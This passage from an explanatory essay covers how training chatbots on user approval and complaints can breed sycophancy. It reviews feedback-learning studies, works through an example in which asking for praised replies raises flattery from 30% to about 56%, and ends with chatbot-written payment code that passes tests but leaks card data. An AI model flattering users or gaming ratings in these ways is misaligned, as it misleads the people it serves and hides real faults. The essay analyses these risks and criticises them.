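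Jin and colleagues have tested parts of this idea. They had a model rewrite replies in response to users' complaints, but discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. They found such filtering essential, but the reward model's scores also depended on a summary of the user's preferences, so it was not an independent check on accuracy. They also report that complaints raised average accuracy on reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. Those complaints came from simulated users who pointed out steps that human annotators had already marked as wrong, so they were nearly always justified.

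Hancock and colleagues' experiment gives some support to using approval only to find faults. Using complaints improved their chatbot, but accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7% when they also trained it on its own replies with high estimated satisfaction. That chatbot chose its replies from a fixed list, so the result may not apply to current models. The result fits Chai's finding that star ratings were better for avoiding bad replies than for finding the best ones.

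Feedback can also be a condition in a different sense. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train a model to produce replies that match a given piece of written feedback. Developers can then ask it for a reply that would earn a comment such as "correct and efficient". In early experiments, this matched or beat standard methods that reduce feedback to a number. The probability of a reply becomes proportional to:

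its original probability × the probability that it gets the requested feedback

Suppose a model corrects a user's mistaken plan 70% of the time and flatters her 30% of the time, and users praise 20% of corrections and 60% of flattering replies. Asking the model for replies that earn praise gives correction a weight of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and flattery a weight of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the model now flatters her 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 56% of the time. This method doesn't limit the influence of approval. Developers could request feedback about accuracy instead, if they had raters who could judge it.

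OpenAI and Meta have also looked at longer-term satisfaction, using return visits as one measure. But a customer can keep using a shopping chatbot while sending back half of what it recommends, so asking about her purchases would reveal more than counting her visits. Even a survey months later could mislead, because a user who had become dependent on a chatbot, as some of GPT-4o's defenders may have, could still say she was satisfied.

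### Matching the remedy to the failure

The best remedy depends on why the baker approved of the wrong answer about her yeast. If she had thrown the packet away and couldn't tell that the answer was wrong, the company should ask her again after she has baked with fresh yeast. If she still had the packet but didn't look at it, a well-timed question about its date would help more than a request for a rating. The self-feeding chatbot would not have asked her for feedback, because she seemed happy, and software that checks messages for complaints would have found none in hers.

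If she already knew that she had barely let the dough rise but liked hearing that the yeast was to blame, giving her more information may not change her rating. In that case, the company has to limit the rating's influence, for example with a separate check on accuracy.

None of these remedies lets her judge code that she can't read. Suppose she asks a chatbot to write the software for her bakery's online payments. A month later, orders are coming in, she has reported every fault she noticed, and the program has passed the company's automatic tests, but it exposes her customers' card details.
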